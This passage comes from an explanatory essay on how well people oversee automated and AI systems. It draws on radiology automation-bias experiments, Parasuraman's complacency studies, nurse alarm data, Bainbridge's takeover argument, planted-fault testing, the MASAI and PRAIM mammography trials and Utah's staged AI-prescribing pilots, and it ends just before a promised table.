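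Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists rate 200 mammograms, either before or after seeing an AI system's rating. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they gave their own rating first, they switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

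The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who sees the AI's answer first might have made the same mistake alone, whereas someone who abandons a correct rating has definitely been misled. It is still discouraging that these radiologists abandoned their correct ratings about a third of the time. A reviewer who judges first must also be willing to stand by that judgement, and must do most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

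In the same study, heatmaps showing radiologists which parts of the image had influenced the AI worked better, and the two figures fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. A heatmap may make a wrong rating easier to check, since a radiologist can see that the AI was reacting to something harmless. But the heatmap session came last, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Sánchez warns that such explanations are approximations, and that a persuasive one can raise trust without making errors easier to spot.

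Bernstein's radiologists also missed fewer of the AI's wrongly cleared cancers, 20.7% instead of 33.0%, in a session where the AI drew a box around anything it considered suspicious. These cancers had no box, because the AI had called them normal. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, which readers could then use on the unmarked ones. That would support the main hope behind tiering, that attention saved on some cases moves to others. But this session came last for everyone, so the radiologists had already seen the same X-rays three times, which could also explain the improvement.

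Taib and colleagues recommend changing the AI instead. If readers can dismiss false alarms but can't catch the cancers the AI misses, developers should set it to miss as few cancers as possible. But lowering a given system's threshold also produces more marks. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Readers could also start ignoring the marks if there are too many, as happened with drug alerts. The advice also depends on false alarms being easy to dismiss, which was true in Nottingham but not for Lyell's students or Bernstein's radiologists.

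The best-tested remedy is to warn people when AI advice may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial, randomised 72 physicians with AI training. It again used six cases, with errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

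The traffic light sorts recommendations by how likely they are to be wrong, the part of risk that hospital alerts mostly leave out. It also points out errors that physicians would otherwise have to find themselves, so the improvement doesn't require them to be more vigilant in general. But the other models have to detect the error. This was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers inserted the mistakes by hand and the other models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. If several models independently made the same mistake, the light could be green, which would give the physician another reason to accept the wrong answer.

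## Studies of people who supervise a running system

A human-over-the-loop system acts whether or not its supervisor is paying attention, unlike in the experiments with wrong advice, where nothing happened to a patient until a clinician made a decision. The supervisor has to notice a failure, understand it, and intervene before it does harm. The detection rate in the earlier formula therefore becomes the probability of noticing a failure multiplied by the probability of correcting a noticed failure in time. A supervisor who notices 80% of failures and corrects 60% of those in time prevents harm from only 48% of all failures.

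### Watching gauges while doing something else

The classic experiments on supervision are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. When they had several tasks, they kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the system for faults. They had to catch any fault the software missed.

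*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in more detail for a group of 24 adults. In each ten-minute block, the pointers on four gauges drifted away from their normal position 16 times. Usually the software lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. After that the fault disappeared by itself, so people got no sign that they had missed it.

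In the constant-reliability condition, the software caught 14 of 16 faults (87.5%) in every block for half of the participants and nine of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

The two groups were about equally good at catching the software's failures at first. The variable-reliability group soon improved, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80% of them. The constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low, and the gap was statistically significant in every block after the first. Both groups had caught most faults when they did all the monitoring themselves, so lack of ability doesn't explain the low rate.

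People whose software missed seven faults in every block did not do significantly better than those whose software missed two. They seem to have stopped looking because the software was predictable, even when it was predictably bad, rather than because they trusted a reliable system too much. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people decide early how a system behaves and don't revise that view unless something changes. The similar results at two and seven failures are also evidence against the rarity of failures as the explanation here, although the subgroups were small and even two failures in ten minutes is a lot.

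The researchers had told everyone to focus on the steering and fuel tasks, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. But they had also said that the software was imperfect and needed supervision. Both groups got the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the gap between them.

For the last 20 minutes, the software stopped correcting faults altogether. The constant-reliability group then caught more of them, but even with the gauges in plain view, it still caught fewer than the variable-reliability group, which had been watching all along.

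### When supervision is the only task

When people in the 1993 experiments had no task except monitoring, they caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which complacency comes from competition between tasks. It also suggests the obvious remedy of giving supervisors no other work.

That remedy probably wouldn't work for a whole working day. Each session lasted only half an hour, and a gauge went out of range about every 40 seconds if faults were as frequent as in the multi-task version. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites research from the 1940s and 1950s as showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research,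 one study of baggage screeners found that performance fell after only ten minutes when their workload was high.

Simple practice does not overcome complacency either, according to the abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

### Nurses and bedside alarms

Hospital nurses often look after several patients whose monitors sound an alarm when, for example, a heart rate or oxygen level crosses a limit. The nurse has to decide whether to stop what they are doing and go to the bedside. These alarms are a good test of how people respond when they supervise many things at once and nearly every alarm is unnecessary, although the supervisor of an AI system that fails silently gets no such signal.

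Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, filmed patients' rooms and matched the video to the monitors' records. This let his team identify actionable alarms, those where the patient needed an intervention or a consultation. In an early study of about 5,000 alarms, 13% of those in intensive care and 1% of those on an ordinary ward were actionable, according to The Hospitalist's *More alarms mean slower response in PICU, pediatric wards* (2015). Nurses exposed to more than 80 non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours took over twice as long to respond as those exposed to 29 or fewer. Bonafide thought alarm fatigue was the most likely explanation, but said a larger study would look at other factors, such as how ill the patients were and how many each nurse had.

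In the larger study, the link with recent alarms disappeared. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the team recorded 11,745 alarms from 100 children, of which 50 (0.4%) were actionable. When the nurse was outside the room, the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect it, but several other things did:

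| Circumstance | Median response | Median response otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| The patient was on the complex care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
| An earlier alarm from the patient had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
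| No family member was in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |

Most of these differences seem to reflect nurses' judgement. They went sooner to patients who were more likely to be in trouble and later to children whose parents could call for help. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms in general. But the one-minute average could hide a dangerous delay. With at most 50 actionable alarms, one child could have waited ten minutes without pushing the average above a minute.

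The number of alarms, rather than neglect, can explain the ten-minute delay. Over 551 hours of filming, each child's monitor produced about 21 alarms an hour. A nurse with three such patients would face 64 an hour and, at one minute per visit, would have no time for anything else. The nurses had to ignore or postpone most alarms, so the important question was whether they chose the right ones.

This is the best evidence so far that people can respond to severity. These nurses responded nearly nine times as fast to alarms for lethal rhythms, whereas clinicians at the Brigham treated drug alerts labelled as severe almost like moderate ones. This may be partly because nurses can tell how serious an alarm is before deciding whether to act. Marjorie Funk, a nursing professor at Yale, told HealthDay that alarms for serious events sound different and that nurses respond to them immediately. A nurse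 who knows the patient also has information that the monitor lacks.

The results on fatigue are mixed. Nurses got slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which suggests that they tired, even if the number of recent false alarms wasn't the cause. New nurses responded twice as fast as the others, perhaps because the others had become desensitized to alarms or had learned which ones they could ignore. The study had too few actionable alarms to show whether experienced nurses were also slower to respond to those.

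The difference between nurses with one patient and nurses with several resembles the difference between single and multiple tasks in the laboratory. But hospitals tend to give a nurse only one patient when that patient is very ill, and statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for how ill the patients were.

### Attempts to reduce alarms

By 2015, Bonafide's team was running a cluster-randomised trial of a dashboard that showed staff where alarms were most frequent and guided them through ways to reduce the number. Other hospitals have widened the limits that trigger an alarm. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of research in intensive care, includes a non-randomised US study in which adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43% without compromising patient safety.

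A cut of that size would be welcome on any ward, but nearly all the remaining alarms might still be non-actionable. If the Philadelphia ward had removed 43% of its non-actionable alarms and kept all 50 actionable ones, the actionable share would have risen from 0.4% to 0.7%. A nurse would still have good reason to expect each alarm to be unimportant.

Few studies measure whether nurses then respond better. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of intensive-care alarms that nurses dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after their unit introduced a manual. However, the researchers counted ignoring an alarm as ineffective, so a nurse who recognised a false alarm and ignored it would have lowered this share.

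Another approach is to help nurses sort the alarms they get. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a wearable device that does this in a simulated 20-bed unit. Sixteen nurses worked with and without it in a randomised experiment, and the researchers concluded that it could help nurses reach patients who needed them much sooner. But the simulation was less demanding than the Philadelphia ward. It had 20 alarms an hour, about as many as a single child's monitor produced there, and 10% of them were actionable.

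### The problem of taking over

A supervisor has to notice a failure and then take control. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation makes taking control harder. Her paper is an argument based on industrial plants and aircraft, not an experiment, but it remains the standard account of the takeover problem.

An operator who controls a plant by hand knows the current readings and also keeps in mind what they have just done, what they expect to happen next and what they plan to do about it. This understanding takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

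The other difficulty is that operators who have only watched a process for months lose some of their skill at controlling it. They become more like beginners, who overshoot and then overcorrect, whereas an expert changes the process smoothly with few actions. After taking over, they may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged adjustment. They also usually take over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal.

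A good automatic system can also hide a developing problem. If a pipe slowly leaks, a controller that keeps the pressure steady will compensate, and the readings will look normal until the controller can no longer keep up. The supervisor then learns about the problem only when it is already serious. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor themselves for unusual changes and fail in an obvious way.

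Experiments support parts of this argument. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* studied people who had to take a task back from automation. When the automation had been doing more of the work, people who felt more engaged took over faster, and people with a higher workload were less accurate. An earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues found that people took over more slowly as their trust increased, but the newer experiment found no effect of trust. Staying engaged may therefore matter more for a quick takeover than distrusting the automation.

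Short periods of automation seem harmless. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people alternated between doing a task by hand for ten minutes and letting software do it for ten minutes. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they resumed the task. Bainbridge was worried about operators who have not had control for months, and a laboratory study can hardly reproduce such a long gap.

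Her practical advice depends on how much time a failure leaves:

| Situation | Bainbridge's advice |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can safely be left for several minutes | A person can work out what is wrong and shut it down |
| There is some time, but not enough to think the problem through | Use responses that operators have practised often on a realistic simulator, and automate any steps they have no time for |
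| Failure takes only seconds | Respond automatically, and if that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, don't build the process |

A supervisor is an adequate safeguard in only some of these situations, however attentive they are.

### Planting faults

To keep baggage screeners alert for threats that almost never appear, airports use software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs or knives to images of some passengers' bags. When a screener detects one, the software immediately identifies it as artificial. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

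It is harder to establish whether planting threats helps people find real ones, because real ones are so rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes four laboratory experiments on a similar method. Researchers scattered artificial targets among ordinary searches and gave feedback on them, which improved detection of rare targets. This is encouraging, since most other methods of getting people to miss fewer rare targets have failed. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers examine fewer objects when targets are rare, so planted targets might help partly by making people look more thoroughly.

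Planted errors would also let an organisation measure the detection rate, because it knows where all of them are. With 100 planted errors, it can estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. If an AI system errs once in 1,000 actions, adding 20 planted errors to every 1,000 actions would raise the error rate the reviewer encounters from 0.1% to about 2%.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some artificial threats look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Screeners who learn to spot a badly pasted image of a gun may score well and still miss a real gun. An AI system's most dangerous errors may also be ones nobody thought to plant.

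Bainbridge had a different objection, that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often just to keep them alert. She cites an experiment in which people with a computer aid still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work. Airports avoid much of this loss of trust because the planted threat appears to belong to a passenger and doesn't look like a fault in the machine. An organisation that plants errors in an AI system's output could reduce the loss of trust by revealing each planted error straight away.

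It is also easier to plant tests for people who approve actions than for people who supervise a running system. A false action in an approval queue can be harmless, because the software can discard it even if the reviewer approves it. To test someone supervising a live system, an organisation would have to show them a fault that isn't happening, and they might respond by interfering with a process that was working properly.

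### Handing control back

The other remedy researchers have tested is to return the task to the supervisor from time to time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) again had people monitor automated engine gauges while doing other tasks by hand. They tested two ways of temporarily returning the gauge task to the person, one of which depended on how well that person had been monitoring. Both improved detection of the automation's failures.

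Bainbridge had similarly suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. This would maintain their skills and their knowledge of the process as well as their attention. Where this is impractical, she recommended simulators, although a simulator can only include faults that someone has anticipated.

Periodic manual control gives up some of the savings expected from automation, and the person may do the task worse than the machine. It is also impossible for some systems. Nobody could allocate Grab's 5,000 trips a minute by hand, though an employee could process payments manually for an hour a week. Mitchell and colleagues propose related measures for people who oversee AI agents, including rotating the overseers and deliberately adding friction at important points. These measures have some basis in earlier research on automation, but the 1996 experiment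 is not evidence that they would work for agents.

### Is supervision a lighter form of approval?

Supervision takes less of a person's time per decision than approval does, but it is a different task and in some ways a harder one. A supervisor has to decide when to look, and the system keeps acting while the supervisor works out what is wrong. The order of PDPC's three levels obscures this difference by making supervision look like a milder version of approval.

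Suppose the payment system mentioned earlier, which an employee monitors on a dashboard, sends 100 payments a minute and starts sending them to the wrong accounts. If the employee takes five minutes to notice and another 15 to work out what is wrong before stopping it, the system will have sent 2,000 payments. If the bank can recall payments for a day, little harm is done. If payments are final, the employee has limited the damage but prevented none of those 2,000 errors. An employee who could pause the system as soon as they became suspicious would cut the number to 500, which is a good reason to make pausing easy.

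Supervision can also work better than approval. The Philadelphia nurses reached the children who needed them within a minute on average, despite hundreds of false alarms for each real one. They had alarms to alert them, different sounds for different dangers, and knowledge of their patients. If a system can reliably detect when its situation is unusual, a supervisor it alerts occasionally may catch more problems than an approver who has to click through every routine action. Developers who let a coding agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong don't have to approve each action, but they often lack such alerts.

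The choice between the two therefore depends heavily on whether a person has enough time to notice, understand and act between the first visible sign of a failure and irreversible harm. Neither axis of PDPC's matrix measures this. Its footnote on reversibility comes closest, but reversible errors can still accumulate faster than anyone can undo them.

Severe but improbable harm is particularly hard to supervise because supervisors who rarely see it are less likely to be watching when it happens and less practised at taking over. Requiring their approval before the system acts would remove the time pressure, but they would still rarely encounter such harm.

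## Trials and deployments that sort patients by risk score

The best evidence in favour of tiering comes from breast cancer screening. Radiologists in screening programmes read many mammograms (breast X-rays), nearly all of them normal, and European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one. If software can estimate how likely a mammogram is to show cancer, a programme can use a second reader only for the riskiest ones. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this in southwest Sweden by randomly assigning women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The final analysis covers 105,915 women.

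### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure for the AI group:

1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score.
2. Mammograms with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The second radiologist could see what the first had decided, as is normal in that region.
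3. Radiologists saw the score from the start. If it was 8 or higher, they read the image once without help and then switched on marks around the areas the AI found suspicious.
4. If the score was in the top 1%, they were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

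Missing a cancer is serious whatever the score, so these tiers sort by probability, unlike those of most hospital drug alerts. Lång and colleagues' interim analysis shows how well the software sorted the first 39,996 women in the AI group, apart from 306 who got no score:

| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–7** | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
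| **8–9** | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| **10** | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The top tier held 7% of the women and 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists reading that tier found a cancer in about one mammogram in 14, compared with one in 164 across the whole AI group. Tiering by severity made errors rarer among the reviewed cases in the earlier invented example, but sorting by probability makes them more common. That should weaken the prevalence effect where it would do the most harm.

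Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores because they expected them to miss fewer cancers when they knew cancer was likely, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was unlikely. They describe this as taking advantage of the bias that AI introduces.

The table probably makes the software look slightly better than it is, because it counts only cancers that radiologists found, and they had more help with high-scoring exams. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of **interval cancers** did. These are cancers that screening doesn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due.

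### Results after two years of follow-up

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The numbers of readings and of cancers found at screening come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
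|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues estimate that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time across the first 80,000 women, assuming a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour.

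The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that turn up between screenings. A programme can find more cancers by detecting harmless ones, but that wouldn't reduce interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard screening. It led to 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it passed, but the upper end of the interval was close to the limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes the 12% reduction to AI, but the difference was 82 cancers against 93 and could easily be due to chance.

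The higher sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, in which case earlier treatment could help, or cancers that would never have caused harm. Excluding all 65 would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77%. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, which is somewhat reassuring.

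Even interpreted cautiously, this result is good for tiering. Radiologists did a little over half as many readings, and patients seem to have been at least as safe.

### What MASAI leaves open

Every mammogram in MASAI still had a human reader. In a statement reprinted by ecancer, Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final analysis, says the study doesn't support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. In the lower tier, the trial compared one reader with two, which is a much smaller change than removing human review.

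The trial also tested sorting together with the marks and the visible scores, so it can't show what sorting would achieve alone. Sorting accounts for most of the saved work. The extra cancers probably came mainly from the marks and scores, because removing a second reader should, if anything, reduce detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection was 13.8% higher with AI support in a Korean programme that doesn't use sorting and has one radiologist read each mammogram. A trial could separate the effect of sorting from that of the marks by giving some radiologists the marks while keeping two readers for everyone.

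In the full trial, the software put 655 mammograms in the top 1% of risk scores. Radiologists had been told to recall nearly all of these women but recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign of how much work radiologists did to discard false alarms. It is evidence that the radiologists made their own decisions, although some of the women they didn't recall may have had cancer.

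The trial showed no sign of growing complacency over its 20 months. The AI group had found 20% more cancers than the other group after the first 80,000 women and 29% more by the end, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and trusting it more. But the feedback radiologists got builds trust faster than it corrects misplaced trust, because every woman they recalled had further tests that showed whether a flag was right, while an interval cancer might take two years to show that a low score was wrong. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could lead to over-reliance over time.

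All the reading took place at one unit, with mostly experienced radiologists, one model of X-ray machine and one AI system. Other programmes would need to check their thresholds on their own patients, as Kelly and colleagues found in London.

### Germany's prompt for second thoughts

The German PRAIM study followed 119 radiologists at 12 sites as they screened 461,818 women (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It shows how radiologists behave when nobody tells them how to use AI software. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and both were free to choose in each case between their old viewing software and a new viewer with AI.

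The AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed the radiologist nothing about these unless they judged the mammogram to be unsuspicious. A prompt called the **safety net** then displayed the suspicious area and a request to reconsider. The radiologist could reject the prompt or change their assessment. In the German programme, one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to a meeting of at least three radiologists.

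Radiologists using the AI viewer took a median of 16 seconds to read mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. These times would fit with tiering moving attention to where it's needed, but Eisemann and colleagues couldn't time readings in the old software for comparison. Normal mammograms may be quicker to read even without a tag, and safety-net cases take longer partly because the radiologist has to look twice.

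The safety net fared much better than most drug alerts:

| Stage | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw the prompt | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed their assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer | 204 |

About 9% of the prompts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, almost the same as the positive predictive value in the invented example of drug alerts. Yet radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, while clinicians override most drug alerts. Several things could explain the difference. The prompt appeared for fewer than one mammogram in 100. Accepting it meant only that colleagues would discuss the case, whereas accepting a drug alert may mean rewriting an order. The prompt also appeared only when the radiologist and the software disagreed, so it was never redundant. Eisemann and colleagues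 plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 prompts.

Some radiologists also used the AI viewer in a way its designers hadn't expected. They read the normal-tagged mammograms, which the viewer could list together for fast reading, and then switched to their old software for the rest. As a result, the safety net couldn't help them with the mammograms most likely to show cancer. They switched because the new viewer didn't work well with colleagues' software in case discussions and, for much of the study, couldn't enlarge all four images at once. A tiering scheme can send the right cases to the top tier and still fail because that tier is more awkward to work in.

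This switching also makes PRAIM weaker evidence than MASAI. After adjusting for it, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Recalls were slightly lower with AI after adjustment, but before adjustment they were higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in many ways and it held up, but the size of the benefit depends on it. Vara, which makes the software, also employs some of the researchers.

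### How AI can mislead readers and still help them

In Nottingham, readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed than they did alone, and Dratsch's radiologists often followed wrong ratings. In Sweden and Germany, radiologists with AI found more cancers. These results are compatible, because a trial measures the gains where the AI is right minus the losses where it is wrong:

change in detection rate = q × g − (1 − q) × l

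Here q is the share of cancers that the AI flags, g is the increase in detection among those, and l is the fall in detection among the rest.

In Nottingham, readers' detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell by about 32 percentage points (from 71% to 39%). The AI had flagged 26 of the 40 cancers in the test set (65%), so detection of flagged cancers would have to rise by more than 17 points for readers to find more cancers overall with the AI than without it. If the AI flagged 90% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points would be enough. The same readers with the same software could therefore do worse in an experiment where the AI misses many cancers and better in a real screening programme where it misses few.

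PRAIM allows a rough estimate of both terms, because the software scored every mammogram, including those that both radiologists read without AI. Radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 normal-tagged mammograms in the group without AI, and 20 among 154,891 in the AI group. At the first group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the "normal" tag may have led them to miss about 16. But they found 204 cancers after a safety-net prompt, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway.

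The estimate of 16 is shaky. With so few cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, and radiologists chose which software to use, so the two groups' mammograms may have differed. But the gap is in the direction expected from the laboratory experiments, and Eisemann and colleagues say that the tag may reduce false alarms by exploiting automation bias.

MASAI can't supply a better estimate yet, because the software never scored the control group's mammograms. The researchers plan to store the trial's images for reanalysis. Running the AI on the control group's images would show how often two unaided radiologists caught cancers that the AI would have scored low.

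In screening, the benefit of finding many more cancers that the AI flags may far outweigh the harm of missing a few that it doesn't. But where an AI system does the whole task and a person is there only to stop its mistakes, a successful screening trial is no evidence that the person will catch many of them.

### Leaving the lowest tier unread

The radiologists who read MASAI's 30,464 lowest-scoring mammograms found six cancers, about one for every 5,000 readings. At 50 readings an hour, a radiologist would work about 100 hours to find one cancer, which raises the question of whether anyone should read these mammograms at all.

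Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI (the actual increase was 17.6%), and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

The two studies imply similar losses from leaving the lowest tier unread:

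| | Mammograms left unread | Cancers lost | Lost per 10,000 unread | Share of cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MASAI, scores 1–7** | 30,464 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.5% |
| **PRAIM, tagged normal, read with AI** | 154,891 | 20 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| **PRAIM, tagged normal, read without AI** | 107,164 | 25 | 2.3 | 2.1% |

The table excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, because leaving those mammograms unread wouldn't change what happened to the women.

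The difference between the two PRAIM rows matters to anyone who wants to use such figures to justify removing a reviewer. The row with AI measures what radiologists add when they already know that the software has classified a mammogram as normal. If they had stopped looking at those mammograms, they would have found no cancers, and their complacency would have made their review appear unnecessary. The row without AI is a better guide to what an attentive radiologist would catch.

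Even so, there is a strong case for spending radiologists' time elsewhere. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each normal-tagged mammogram. At that rate, reading all 154,891 once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Radiologists spent well under an hour per cancer reading the safety-net prompts, even if the average time was twice the median of 99 seconds.

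The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD analysed AI as the only reader for all women, not just those at low risk. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). "Alone" is a little misleading because, according to Hernström and colleagues, mammograms above the AI's threshold went to a meeting of two radiologists. The AI could clear a woman by itself but could not recall one.

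None of these studies left a mammogram without a human reader, and their miss rates are calculated from what radiologists found. A programme that stopped reading its lowest tier would lose that check, and would learn about most of the cancers it missed from interval cancers or at the next screening. It could keep the check with less reading by having radiologists read a random sample of that tier without telling them the score, though at two cancers per 10,000 mammograms the sample would have to be very large.

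### Utah's staged loosening of oversight

Utah is trying a different approach, in which oversight depends on how many patients the AI has already treated. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

| Patients | What the physician does |
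|---|---|
| **First 100** | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| **Up to the 500th** | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| **After that** | Checks a weekly sample |

The first stage is human-in-the-loop. In the second, the AI acts by itself, but a physician who spots a mistake can still contact the patient. In the third, physicians can catch mistakes this way only for prescriptions in the sample, and the AI is human-out-of-the-loop for the rest.

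The pilot limits the severity of harm before it starts to relax human oversight. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a patient who gets the wrong one can usually stop using it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This liability gives the company a reason to consider the full harm of a missed error, which the rational reviewer in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model may not do.

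An earlier Utah pilot stages oversight in a similar way for more serious conditions. In it, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for diabetes, hypertension and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead reports that they must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is safer, because an AI could do well on 250 common blood pressure prescriptions and badly on a class of drug it had rarely seen.

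Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A 9% disagreement rate would be high for a system about to act alone, although some disagreements may be matters of opinion. The 91% figure could also overstate how often the AI was right, because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews and people who see a recommendation tend to follow it. The state has started an independent review.

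### What a sample of prescriptions can detect

If 1% of an AI's prescriptions are wrong and errors occur independently, a weekly sample of 50 prescriptions has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of containing no errors. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore have nothing to report in most weeks.

A reviewer who catches only some of the errors will report a clean record more often. This table gives the chance of finding no errors at all, using Utah's stages and an invented weekly sample of 50:

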